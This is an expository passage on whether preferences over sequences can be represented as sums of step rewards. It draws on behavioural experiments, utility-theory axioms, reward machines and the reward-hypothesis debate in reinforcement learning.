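The errands example suggests that some goals can't be expressed as step-by-step scores, and a small case proves it. Suppose an agent does either A or B at each of two steps and likes variety, so it ranks AB and BA above AA and BB. Let a₁ and b₁ be the scores for A and B at the first step, and a₂ and b₂ the scores at the second.

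- AB ranks above AA, so a₁ + b₂ > a₁ + a₂, which means that b₂ > a₂.
- BA ranks above BB, so b₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₂, which means that a₂ > b₂.

These can't both be true, so no scores produce this ranking. Discounting the second step doesn't help, since it only changes a₂ and b₂, and the proof holds for any values of those.

Like a weighted sum of goals, step scores can rank every sequence correctly and still rank gambles incorrectly. Suppose another agent has utilities of 10 for AA, 6 for AB, 5 for BA and 0 for BB. If A scores 3 at the first step and 2 at the second, and B scores 0 at both, the totals are 5, 3, 2 and 0, which is the right order. But this agent prefers an even gamble on AB or BA, with an expected utility of 5.5, to an even gamble on AA or BB, with an expected utility of 5. Step scores always give the two gambles the same expected total.

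The same problem arises when we rank an agent's policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2021 theorem that, for some ways of dividing policies into good and bad, no step rewards give every good policy a higher expected total than every bad one. For example, suppose a cleaning robot moves between a kitchen and a bathroom with a red cloth and a blue cloth. To keep it from carrying germs between the rooms, we accept any policy that uses a different cloth in each, whichever cloth goes with which room. This is the earlier preference for variety, with two rooms in place of two steps.

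### How people judge sequences

People often have preferences of this kind. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students to choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, and 86 percent chose the French. Of these, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when offered both dinners, a month apart, 57 percent wanted the Greek dinner first.

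At least 37 percent must have given both answers. No weights for the two months fit both, because the first answer requires more weight on the earlier month and the second requires more on the later one. The students might have made different assumptions about the other evening, but the pattern was the same when the second dinner was at home, which is what most people would have had anyway.

Loewenstein and Prelec suggest several reasons why people prefer sequences that improve. People enjoy looking forward to a treat and like to get unpleasant things over with. They also get used to what they have, so they feel improvements as gains and declines as losses.

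The preference for having the better event last depends on seeing the events as one sequence. Forty-eight visitors to a Chicago museum imagined spending one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. Ninety percent would see the aunt first if the weekends were consecutive, but only 52 percent would if the second weekend was 26 weeks away.

People also like to spread treats out. Another 51 visitors compared plans for five Saturday dinners, with the second and fourth at home in every plan:

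| | First weekend | Third weekend | Fifth weekend | Value by the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | French | Home | Home | 0.40 |
| Plan 2 | Home | French | Home | 0.76 |
| Plan 3 | French | Home | Lobster | 2.64 |
| Plan 4 | Home | French | Lobster | 2.60 |

Between the first two plans, 88 percent preferred plan 2. Between the last two, 51 percent preferred plan 3. The fifth weekend is the same within each pair, so if people added up scores for the weekends, anyone who preferred plan 2 would also prefer plan 4. At least 39 percent preferred plan 2 but not plan 4. Adding scores for pairs of neighbouring weekends wouldn't explain this either, because the French dinner and the lobster are never on neighbouring weekends.

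Loewenstein and Prelec propose the formula

V = Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|,

where uₜ is the utility of weekend t. To find dₜ, we work out how much utility the person would have had by the end of weekend t if the plan's total had arrived in equal weekly amounts, and subtract what they have actually had. It is positive when the better part of the plan is still to come. A positive β represents a liking for improvement, and a negative σ represents a liking for an even spread. The values in the table use utilities of 0 for home, 1 for French and 2 for lobster, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2.

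Only the last term prevents V from being a sum of scores for each weekend. Without it, the formula gives later weekends more weight, with weights rising from 0.8 for the first to 1.2 for the fifth in this example. So adding up scores for each step can represent a steady preference for improvement, but not a preference for spreading treats out.

The period people have in mind also affects how they space out events. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 visitors when they would use two vouchers for fancy dinners. The median delay before the second dinner was more than three times as long for people with a two-year deadline as for people with no deadline. The deadline may have suggested a longer period over which to spread the dinners, even though it gave nobody a reason to wait longer.

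People may judge sequences of payments differently from sequences of meals. In 1991 Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman found that most people preferred a rising salary to a falling one with the same total. Yet someone with the falling salary could save some of the early pay, spend as much each year as they would on the rising salary, and keep the interest. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (Scholten, Read and Sanborn, 2016) reports four experiments on sequences of payments. The results support a different model, in which people weigh the total utility of a sequence against how long it takes to build up.

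### Remembering pain

When people look back on an experience, they may prefer a sequence with more pain in it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still painful for most of them, but less so. When they chose which trial to repeat, 22 picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. In a replication, 24 of 37 did the same.

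Kahneman and colleagues explain this by noting that people seem to judge a painful episode by roughly averaging its worst and last moments, mostly ignoring how long it lasted. For example, if someone's discomfort on a scale from 0 to 10 is 2, then 5, then 8, this rule gives 8, because the last moment is also the worst. Adding a further period at 4 lowers the result to 6. In an earlier experiment, people did judge the longer episode to be less unpleasant.

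The rule also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell at the end of the longer trial, 17 chose to repeat it. Of the other 11, six chose the shorter trial and five chose the longer one.

Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the longer trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned anything that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that someone who had just finished 60 seconds in cold water would choose another 30 seconds over a dry towel. The students chose from memory, whereas the people planning dinners could see each whole sequence, so the dinner choices are better evidence of what people want from a sequence.

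Later research strongly supports the finding that people neglect duration when they judge an experience, but it gives less support to the idea that the worst and last moments have a special role. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results. These moments correlated with people's overall judgements at 0.58, and duration had almost no effect. But the average over the whole experience predicted the judgements about as well.

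*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the exceptions to the rule. Duration matters more when something draws attention to it. For ordinary days and for holidays, the average feeling was the best predictor. *From Experience to Memory* (2019) tested the rule on complex experiences and found a similar result. An average still differs from a sum, because adding a mild pain to a severe one raises the total pain but lowers the average.

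### The value of a life

The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that even if people could perfectly add up the well-being in every moment of a life, the sum would be the wrong way to judge the whole life. He compared a life that starts badly and keeps getting better with one that starts well and keeps getting worse. The two lives may contain the same total well-being, but the improving life seems better.

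We could explain this by giving later years more weight. Velleman has another example that weights can't explain, in which two people each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by many happy years. One of them divorces, finds happiness with someone new, and thinks of the first marriage as wasted time. The other works through the problems and is happy with the same partner, partly because of what they learned in the bad years. The good and bad years come in the same order in both lives, but Velleman thinks the second life goes better because the bad years contributed to the later happiness. If he is right, no formula that uses only how good each moment is can give the value of a life.

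One reply is that the past matters only through its effects on later moments. The person who saved their marriage looks back with satisfaction and the other looks back with regret, so their later years aren't equally good. Loewenstein and Prelec's explanations for liking improvement fit this reply, because looking forward to a treat and getting used to what you have both affect how you feel at particular moments. We can try to separate the two views by supposing that both people completely forget the first ten years. If the second life still seems better, the reply can't be the whole explanation, but it is much less clear that the second life does seem better in this case.

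The reply also depends on what makes a moment good. Suppose someone feels satisfied because they wrongly believe they saved their marriage. If this satisfaction is worth as much as satisfaction with a real success, we can score each moment by how it feels and add up the scores. If it is worth less, a moment's score has to depend on what happened earlier.

### Writing the past into the present state

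A score of this kind is a history-dependent reward, which is a number for a step that also depends on what came before. The standard way to handle it is to include the relevant part of the past in the description of the present state, so that an ordinary step reward is enough. Chess notation does something similar for castling. A player may castle only if their king and rook haven't moved, and we can't always tell this from where the pieces are, so the usual notation for a position also records whether each side may still castle.

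For the agent that likes variety, we include its first action in the state at the second step. The second action then scores 1 if it differs from the first and 0 if it is the same. The first action scores nothing, so AB and BA total 1 while AA and BB total 0.

In 1996 Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove showed how to make this change automatically. A designer describes the behaviour to reward in a logic with terms such as "previously" and "since", and an algorithm works out what the state has to include. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is a list of stages, with rules for moving from one to another and a reward for each move. Here is one for the errands:

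| Current stage | Agent reaches the bank | Agent reaches the post office | Agent reaches home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Bank done | Post office done | No change |
| Bank done | No change | Both done | No change |
| Post office done | Both done | No change | No change |
| Both done | No change | No change | Finished, with a reward of 1 |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think it reasonable to assume that if the present state contains everything an agent needs to predict the future, it also contains everything the agent needs to compare possible futures. This doesn't follow automatically, because an agent that only needs to know where it is to predict where a left turn leads also needs to know which errands it has done to decide whether to go home.

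Adding the past to the state increases the number of states. On a map with 100 places, the four stages in the table give 400 combinations of place and stage. With ten errands, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of completed errands, and so 102,400 combinations. If the reward also depends on the order of the errands, there can be about 9.9 million stages, before counting the places. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to learn what to do in each combination separately. Knowing the reward machine helps, because the agent can use one trip to the bank to learn about every stage at which it might have made that trip.

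Some goals need infinitely many stages. Suppose an agent should visit the bank exactly as often as the post office, with no limit on the number of visits. It has to track the difference between the two counts, which can grow forever.

Other ways of stating goals have different limits. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 of them and argue that none can express all the goals the others can and is also easy to optimise with current methods. They prove, for example, that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express some goals that the other can't. Linear temporal logic builds goals from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The errand goal is written as being eventually at the bank and later at home, and eventually at the post office and later at home.

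If the goal is only to finish the errands eventually, delay doesn't matter. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the house each day, and always finishes the errands once it leaves. It is certain to finish them eventually, so it does as well as an agent that leaves at once. Only an agent that never leaves fails. A reward machine that discounts later rewards can't make such a sharp distinction, because the expected total reward approaches the total for never leaving as the daily chance of leaving falls toward zero.

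### Does every behaviour maximise some utility?

If an outcome can include the whole past, any behaviour maximises some utility function. In 2018 Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, described how to construct one for any agent. A sequence gets a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise, so the agent always gets the highest possible utility. Richard Ngo argued similarly in 2019 that if preferences can be about whole sequences, no behaviour can show that an agent is incoherent. Both were questioning the argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals because they will maximise expected utility. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't predict how such systems will behave just from knowing that they maximise one.

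Carlsmith describes two extreme cases. A rock might be maximising a function that values sitting still. A madman who twitches might be maximising one that gives 1 to twitching in exactly the way he does and 0 to everything else.

We don't always need utilities over whole sequences to describe behaviour as maximising a utility. If an agent's behaviour depends only on its current state, we can assign a reward at each step of 1 for whatever it does in that state and 0 for any other action. This works because we can reward the actions themselves. If only final holdings counted, someone who paid to go round in a circle of trades couldn't be maximising anything, since they could have had the same goods and more money. But counting only final holdings would also rule out caring about promises, errands or variety.

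Carlsmith replies that whether something has preferences, and how we can tell what they are, is a separate question from whether every set of preferences fits some utility function. The theorems about expected utility bear only on the second question, and the answer to it is no, because no utility function fits circular preferences. Shah's function fits what an agent does, but it represents the agent's preferences only if the agent prefers to behave that way.

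To test this for the twitching man, Carlsmith imagines taking him outside the world and offering him two buttons. One creates a world where he twitches exactly as before, and the other a world where he is sane and healthy. If he wanted to twitch in that way, he would consistently press the first button. Carlsmith expects he would twitch until he hit one at random. In 1996, the philosopher James Dreier had already discussed the underlying problem of describing outcomes too finely.

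We can use a similar test for a preference for variety. Suppose an agent does A then B one day, and B then A another day. It might like variety or be acting at random. If we let it choose a whole sequence in advance, and it repeatedly picks AB or BA over AA and BB, those choices are evidence that it prefers variety, separate from the behaviour we wanted to explain.

Carlsmith doesn't try to answer the first question in general, and it is hard to answer for an agent we know only by its behaviour. One sign of a real preference is that it helps us predict choices we haven't seen. If we think someone wants to win at chess, we can predict many of their moves in positions they have never played. Shah's function doesn't help us predict choices in this way, because we have to know what the agent would do before we can write the function.

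## When the value of a sequence is a sum over its steps

A utility function that gives every sequence its own number can fit any behaviour. A sum of step rewards has far fewer numbers to adjust, so it can represent fewer preferences. Economists first worked out which preferences it can represent for sequences that are certain to happen.

### Sure sequences

Suppose someone is comparing plans for a holiday. Their preferences are independent between days if how they rank plans for any set of days never depends on what they will do on the other days. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), the economist Gerard Debreu proved that such a person ranks plans by a sum of values for each day, as long as at least three days matter to them and their preferences are complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps. The daily values are unique except for each day's zero point and a unit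 common to all the days.

With only two days, independence doesn't guarantee that a holiday's value can be written as a sum over its days. If x and y are the hours of sunshine on the two days, someone who ranks holidays by x + y + xy² always prefers more sunshine on either day, but no sum of separate values gives the same ranking. With three or more periods, independence is a strong condition. Many of the museum visitors who planned Saturday dinners violated it, because their choice between the first and third weekends depended on whether they would have lobster on the fifth.

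Debreu's theorem allows a completely different value function for each day. Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, found conditions that connect them, for sequences that never end. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate his two main conditions more simply. One is that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes later. The other, stationarity, applies to two sequences that start in the same way. If we remove the shared first period and move everything else forward by one, the better sequence must still be the better one. Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the person ranks sequences by

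u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are what happens in each period, and ρ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

To see where the constant factor comes from, suppose the person ranks sequences by v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …. If two sequences have the same first period, their ranking depends only on the rest of the sum, v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …. By stationarity, the ranking stays the same if we drop that first period and move everything else one period earlier, which makes the sum v₁(x₂) + v₂(x₃) + …. Two sums that always give the same ranking can differ only in their zero points and a common unit. So, apart from added constants, v₂ is ρ times v₁, v₃ is ρ times v₂, and so on, with the same ρ each time.

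Koopmans concluded that these conditions imply impatience, at least for broad classes of sequences. The conclusion depends on the sequences being endless. If the discount factor ρ were 1, a treat every week forever and a treat every second week forever would both have infinite totals, so the sum couldn't rank one above the other. A holiday of fixed length has a finite total even when ρ is 1, so the theorem gives no reason to care less about next week than about this one in a finite plan.

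Some totals are infinite even when ρ is below 1. If ρ is 0.9 and each period's value is double the previous one's, the discounted values grow by a factor of 1.8 each period. Koopmans never specified which sequences the person has to compare, and his conditions accidentally ruled out unlimited utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues fix this by considering only sequences that are exactly as good as some constant sequence and whose very distant periods hardly affect the ranking.

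They regard stationarity as the condition that evidence about how people choose is most likely to contradict. For example, someone might prefer 100 euros today to 110 next week, but prefer 110 euros in 53 weeks to 100 in 52. Becker and Boyd say that economists adopted sums over time mainly because they simplify the mathematics, and set aside whether such sums are plausible.

### One more condition at a time

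Under uncertainty, a sum that ranks sure sequences correctly can still misrank gambles, so we need conditions on lotteries too. Epstein (1983) extended Koopmans's postulates to lotteries, for agents whose preferences don't depend on the past. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh study agents that move between states. Debreu's theorem doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes that any first step can go with any second step, whereas here each step has to start where the last one ended. They begin with the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and add stronger and stronger conditions:

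| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a step followed by the rest | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | One for each sequence |
| Memorylessness | r + m × utility of the rest | Two for each step |
| Additivity | r + utility of the rest | One for each step |
| Indifference to the path | Value of the last state minus value of the first | One for each state |

We write u(e, x) for the utility of a step e followed by a sequence x, and give the empty sequence a utility of 0.

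Without a further condition, we can still write any utility as a sum. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the sequence so far. But this reward depends on the history, so the agent may have to remember everything that has happened to work it out.

Memorylessness is the condition that an agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures. If it prefers lottery L to lottery M when starting from some state, it must also prefer L to M after any sequence of steps that leads to that state.

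The proof uses the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Take any step e, and consider the lotteries that can follow it. We can score them by u(x), which ignores e, or by u(e, x), which includes it. Both are expected-utility scales, and by memorylessness they rank the lotteries in the same way. They can therefore differ only in zero point and unit, which means that

u(e, x) = r + m·u(x)

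for some number r and some positive number m. If x is empty, this gives u(e) = r, so r is the utility of the step by itself. The multiplier m is the effect of the step on the importance of everything after it.

These multipliers can make someone prefer one sequence to another even though each of its steps is the worse option. Suppose a traveller can take a scenic route, worth 2, or a motorway, worth 1. In the evening they can go to a concert, worth 11, or a dinner, worth 10. The scenic route is so tiring that it halves the value of the evening. The concert is the better choice after either route, so the traveller's preferences are memoryless. But the scenic route followed by the concert is worth 2 + 5.5 = 7.5, while the motorway followed by the dinner is worth 1 + 10 = 11, so the traveller prefers the motorway and the dinner.

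An agent with memoryless preferences doesn't need to consider its past to decide what to do. The past multiplies the utility of every available future by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each, so the same future is best whatever happened before. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that at least one optimal policy therefore depends only on the current state, provided every policy has a value.

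### Setting the multiplier to one

Additivity is a stronger condition. It applies to any two lotteries in which the agent reaches the same state with the same probability p, after the same past. The lotteries differ in what follows that state, and may also differ in what happens if the agent never reaches it. Additivity requires that replacing the shared past with another one in both lotteries never changes which lottery is better.

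Again the key step is short. An even gamble between a sequence x and the empty sequence is the same gamble whichever we mention first. Write it once with x first and once with the empty sequence first, then put the step e in front of whatever comes first. By additivity, the agent must still be indifferent. On one side it now has an even chance of (e, x) or nothing, and on the other an even chance of e alone or x alone. With the formula above, this means that

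r + m·u(x) = r + u(x),

so m must be 1, unless nothing that can follow e has any value or cost. The utility of a sequence is then the sum of its step rewards. The traveller with the tiring route violates additivity, because under a sum, a better route and a better evening always make a better day.

This sum has no discount factor, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to reproduce one. If the run has a 10 percent chance of ending after every step, an agent that adds up its rewards makes the same choices as an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no such risk.

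The last condition is roughly that only the final state matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and diving, where judges score the whole performance. Under this condition, any two routes between the same two states are equally good. We can therefore choose a starting state and define φ(s) as the utility of any route from there to state s. Because utilities add up, a sequence from state s to state s′ must have utility φ(s′) − φ(s).

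A sequence that ends in the state where it began is then worth nothing, which is useful when designers want to add rewards that encourage an agent along the way. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner training for a marathon who also rewards themselves for running faster than the day before. Without an equal penalty for slowing down, the runner can collect endless rewards by alternating slow and fast days. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they are differences in the value of states, as in the formula above.

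### An agent that is memoryless but not additive

Suppose an agent's utility for a sequence is 1 − exp(−aR), where R is the total reward and a is a positive number. This increases with R, so the agent ranks all sure sequences by their total. If a step has reward r and the rest of the sequence has utility u(x), a little algebra gives

u(e, x) = 1 − exp(−ar) + exp(−ar)·u(x).

The agent is therefore memoryless, with the multiplier m = exp(−ar). But m is 1 only if r is 0, so the agent isn't additive.

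For example, let a be about 0.69, so that exp(−a) is one half. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. An even gamble between 0 and 2 has an expected utility of 0.375, so the agent prefers a sure total of 1, which has a utility of 0.5. If we asked only about sure sequences, we would think this agent just added up its rewards.

With most other nonlinear functions of the total reward R, the agent's choices depend on the rewards it has already received. Suppose the utility is the square root of R, and the agent can choose between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. If it has no reward so far, the sure option has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble about 0.87, so it takes the sure option. If it already has 9, the sure option has an expected utility of about 3.16 and the gamble about 3.23, so it gambles. With the exponential form, earlier rewards never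 change how the agent chooses between gambles on later ones.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated what he called the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which preferences make it true.

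They consider preferences over lotteries of histories, which are finite sequences of what the agent observes and does. To the four axioms they add one they call temporal γ-indifference. Each possible step e has a number γ from 0 to 1, and the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries for any histories x and y:

- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of (e, x), and y otherwise
- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of (e, y), and x otherwise.

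If γ is 1, both are fair coin tosses that give the agent x on one side and y on the other. They differ only in whether e comes before x or before y. The agent must not care which one e delays, even if x is wonderful and y is dull.

We can turn the axiom into an equation by setting the expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ:

u(e, x) + γu(y) = u(e, y) + γu(x).

Rearranging gives

u(e, x) − u(e, y) = γ(u(x) − u(y)).

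So putting e first shrinks the difference between any two futures by the factor γ. If y is the empty history, this becomes u(e, x) = u(e) + γu(x). The reward for the step is u(e), and γ is its discount factor. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility of this form, and also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

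The theorem also provides a way to measure the two numbers with the standard gamble. If a step by itself has a utility of 10 and the same step twice in a row has a utility of 19, its reward is 10 and its discount factor is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. The number of questions needed depends on the number of different steps, which is usually far smaller than the number of histories.

The theorem covers more than sums with one fixed discount rate, because the discount factor can vary from step to step. A factor of 0 makes everything after that step irrelevant, which is how the theorem handles tasks that end. Even the agent with utility 1 − exp(−aR) satisfies all five axioms if none of its rewards is negative, because its discount factor at each step, exp(−ar), then lies between 0 and 1. Whether such an agent supports Sutton's hypothesis depends on whether we still call it a sum when the discount depends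 on the reward. If some of its rewards are negative, the discount factor exceeds 1 at those steps and the agent violates the fifth axiom, though it is still memoryless.

For tasks without an end, Bowling and colleagues compare policies by their expected totals after n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if its total is at least as high for every n from some point on. This lets them compare policies whose totals grow forever. If one policy earns 3 per step on average and another earns 2, the first policy's total will eventually be higher and stay higher.

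### Good and bad periods together

A sum rules out a kind of caution that seems quite natural. Suppose each of your next two years will be either good or bad, and a coin toss decides which. In the first gamble, you get either two good years or two bad ones. In the second, you get one of each, and the coin decides which comes first. As with the gambles on pay and free days, a sum makes the two equally good, with or without discounting. Someone who prefers the second gamble is averse to correlation between periods.

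In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility, and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2018) tested this on a representative sample of adults in Denmark. Participants made 40 choices between lotteries that paid money on two dates, between two weeks and a year apart. Lottery A paid a large amount on the first date and a small one on the second with probability p, and the reverse otherwise. Lottery B paid the large amount on both dates with probability p, and the small amount on both otherwise. The probability p rose from 10 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

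Both lotteries offer the same chances on the first date, so under a sum only the second date matters. On that date, the chance of the large amount is p under B and 1 − p under A. A person who adds up utilities should therefore switch from A to B when p reaches 50 percent, whatever their discount factor and however much they dislike risk on a single date. Someone who still chooses A when p is 60 percent is giving up a higher chance of the large amount on the second date to avoid getting the small amount twice. Andersen and colleagues found that people were averse to correlation, and concluded that a sum is not an appropriate model of their preferences.

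To estimate how averse they were, Andersen and colleagues used the utility

(D₁u(x₁) + D₂u(x₂))^(1−η) / (1 − η),

where D₁ and D₂ are discount factors for the two dates. If η is 0, this is the ordinary discounted sum. If η is positive, the person is averse to correlation. The extra number also solves a problem for economists. In a sum, the shape of u determines both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to move spending from one period to another. People seem very reluctant to move spending, so a sum implies that they dislike risk to an absurd degree. With η in the formula, the two can differ.

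Money is an imperfect test of preferences about time, because someone who gets a large payment today can save it for later and so may care mainly about the total. If they dislike risk in the total, they will choose A for that reason alone, even if they don't mind two bad years in a row. Andersen and colleagues assume that people couldn't borrow or save to rearrange the payments.

In an earlier experiment, in 1980, Detlof von Winterfeldt used goods instead of dates, offering 18 people lotteries over petrol and minced beef. For example, they might compare an even chance of getting either both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of beef or nothing with an even chance of getting either just the petrol or just the beef. All but two were averse to lotteries like the first, which paired good outcomes with good and bad with bad. Two other early studies, which asked about hypothetical choices, had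 conflicting results on whether people care how the outcomes are paired.

Rohde and Yu (2023), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured people's attitudes to correlation between outcomes at different times, without assuming a particular formula. On average, people disliked positive correlation, in which good outcomes go with good ones, and liked negative correlation, in which good outcomes go with bad ones. But attitudes varied a lot, and many people were insensitive to correlation, so their choices fit a sum in this respect.

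For most people in the experiment, attitudes to positive and negative correlation didn't match. Suppose two separate coin tosses decide whether each year is good, so that each of the four combinations has a 25 percent chance. We get the same chances if we toss a coin to choose between the positively correlated gamble and the negatively correlated one. By expected utility, the value of two separate tosses must therefore be halfway between the values of those two gambles. If someone dislikes positive correlation more or less than they like negative correlation, no utility function over sequences can represent their preferences, whether or not it is a sum.

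Tsetlin and Winkler showed in *Multiattribute utility satisfying a preference for combining good with bad* (2009) that an expected-utility maximiser who likes more of everything, and always prefers to combine good lotteries with bad ones, should have a utility function that is a weighted average of exponentials. A single exponential is memoryless, but an average of several usually isn't. As the person gains more, the most cautious exponentials matter less, so the person becomes more willing to take risks.

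### Learning the result early

Suppose you have taken an exam and can find out on Monday or on Friday whether you passed. You can't do anything with the result before Friday, and your chance of having passed is the same either way. Both options yield the same sequences of events with the same probabilities, so a utility over those sequences must rank the options equally. But you might prefer Monday to end the suspense, or Friday to have a few more days of hope.

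David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory of such preferences in 1978. The agent works backwards instead of multiplying the probabilities through to get a single lottery over sequences, and the day on which it learns a result matters when it averages over chance events. For example, suppose passing is worth 10 and failing 0, with an even chance of each, and on Monday the agent values its future by squaring the value it expects on Friday. If it learns the result on Monday, it has an even chance of 100 or 0, which averages 50. If it learns on Friday, it expects a value of 5, which squares to 25, so it prefers to learn early. If it took square roots instead of squares, it would prefer to wait.

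If the agent applies a linear function instead of a curved one, the order of averaging makes no difference and the agent doesn't care when it learns the result. The formula r + m·u(x) is linear in u(x), so none of the agents with step rewards and multipliers prefers to learn the result earlier or later. We could include such a preference by treating "found out on Monday" as part of the outcome, as we did with the fair coin toss in Diamond's example. The sequence would then describe what the agent knows at each point as well as what happens.

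### Goals that step rewards can't express

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues proved that some sets of acceptable policies have no matching step rewards. They gave two kinds of counterexample, one of which includes the cleaning robot that must use a different cloth in each room. Bowling and colleagues show that this requirement violates temporal γ-indifference, for the same reason that a preference for variety cannot be expressed as step scores.

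The other kind involves situations that never arise. Suppose a robot always stays in the kitchen, but we want it to have a policy of using the blue cloth if it were ever in the bathroom. A policy of using the red cloth there leads to the same sequences, so rewards can't favour one policy over the other. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, since they define goals as preferences about what happens. If somebody could carry the robot into the bathroom, we might care about the difference, but then sequences that start in the bathroom are possible, and rewards can distinguish the two policies.

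In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate also found that step rewards can't express some tasks that involve several objectives, sensitivity to risk, or what the agent would be able to do. An example of the last kind is exploring a building while always keeping a way back to the entrance. Whether the agent could still return depends on the building's layout as well as the steps it takes.

Bowling and colleagues give a simple case of sensitivity to risk. An agent first gets a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is its average total reward minus a penalty for variance in that total. If it always chooses 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, the total is always 1 and the variance is 0. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than twice the variance, but it requires the agent to remember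 its first reward.

We can produce this behaviour with step rewards if we include the first reward in the state, but those step rewards don't necessarily represent the agent's preferences. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. The agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1, but an even gamble on 2 or 1 scores only 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, less than a sure 1. This violates independence, so including more of the past in the state doesn't help.

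Subramani and colleagues compare methods by the rankings of policies that each can express across all possible environments. One way to go beyond step rewards is to apply a function to the total, as with 1 − exp(−aR). They prove that if we can use any function, this is as expressive as giving every sequence its own utility. For example, suppose an agent chooses A or B at each step, A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and the discount factor is one tenth. The sequence A, B, B, A then has a total of 0.110, and its digits show which action the agent chose at each step. A function of this total can therefore give any utility to any sequence. But the total is then only a record of the past, and we lose the simplicity that made step rewards attractive.

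Even a separate utility for every sequence can't express some rankings of policies. Suppose we want a delivery robot to succeed at least half the time, but don't care about its success rate beyond that. If we give success a higher utility than failure, a 90 percent success rate ranks above 60 percent, and if we give them the same utility, 60 percent ranks no higher than 10 percent. We can express this goal by applying a threshold to the expected value instead of to the outcome, but the resulting ranking violates the axioms.

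Other methods have limits too. A formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false of a sequence, so it can't strictly rank three options that each lead to a different sequence for certain. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run ignores anything that happens only in the first thousand steps. Subramani and colleagues assume a fixed discount factor when they assess step rewards, so their results might change if the factor could vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow.

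### The dispute over a single reward

In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximise reward. This goes further than the reward hypothesis, which is only about how to describe goals. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number is not enough to build artificial general intelligence or to align it with human values, and that agents need a separate reward for each objective.

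The theorems bear on part of this dispute. Shuwa Miura proved that several rewards, each with a minimum that the agent has to reach, can pick out some sets of acceptable policies that no single reward can, though not every set. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power requires violating at least one axiom. In the automated taxi case, for example, minimum levels for averages violate independence and continuity. So the dispute is partly about whether it is ever reasonable to violate the axioms. Subramani and colleagues raise this question about their own examples, asking whether the goals in them are reasonable or at fault. None of these results shows how to build intelligence, which is what Silver and colleagues were mainly writing about.

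Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things don't satisfy its axioms. One of their arguments is that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. This is a weak argument about goals, because completeness is about whether one agent can compare outcomes. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if nobody can rank it against grass.

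Their second argument is about individual animals, which have to keep their temperature, water and acidity within limits and so may treat each one as a minimum to reach instead of an amount to maximise. Like the taxi with a limit on its average risk, an animal that gathers as much food as possible within a risk limit can violate independence, and may do best by choosing at random when to forage. This shows that a fixed risk limit conflicts with the axioms, but it doesn't show whether animals have such a limit. An animal with a strong enough aversion to dying might also avoid most risks, and a single reward could represent that.

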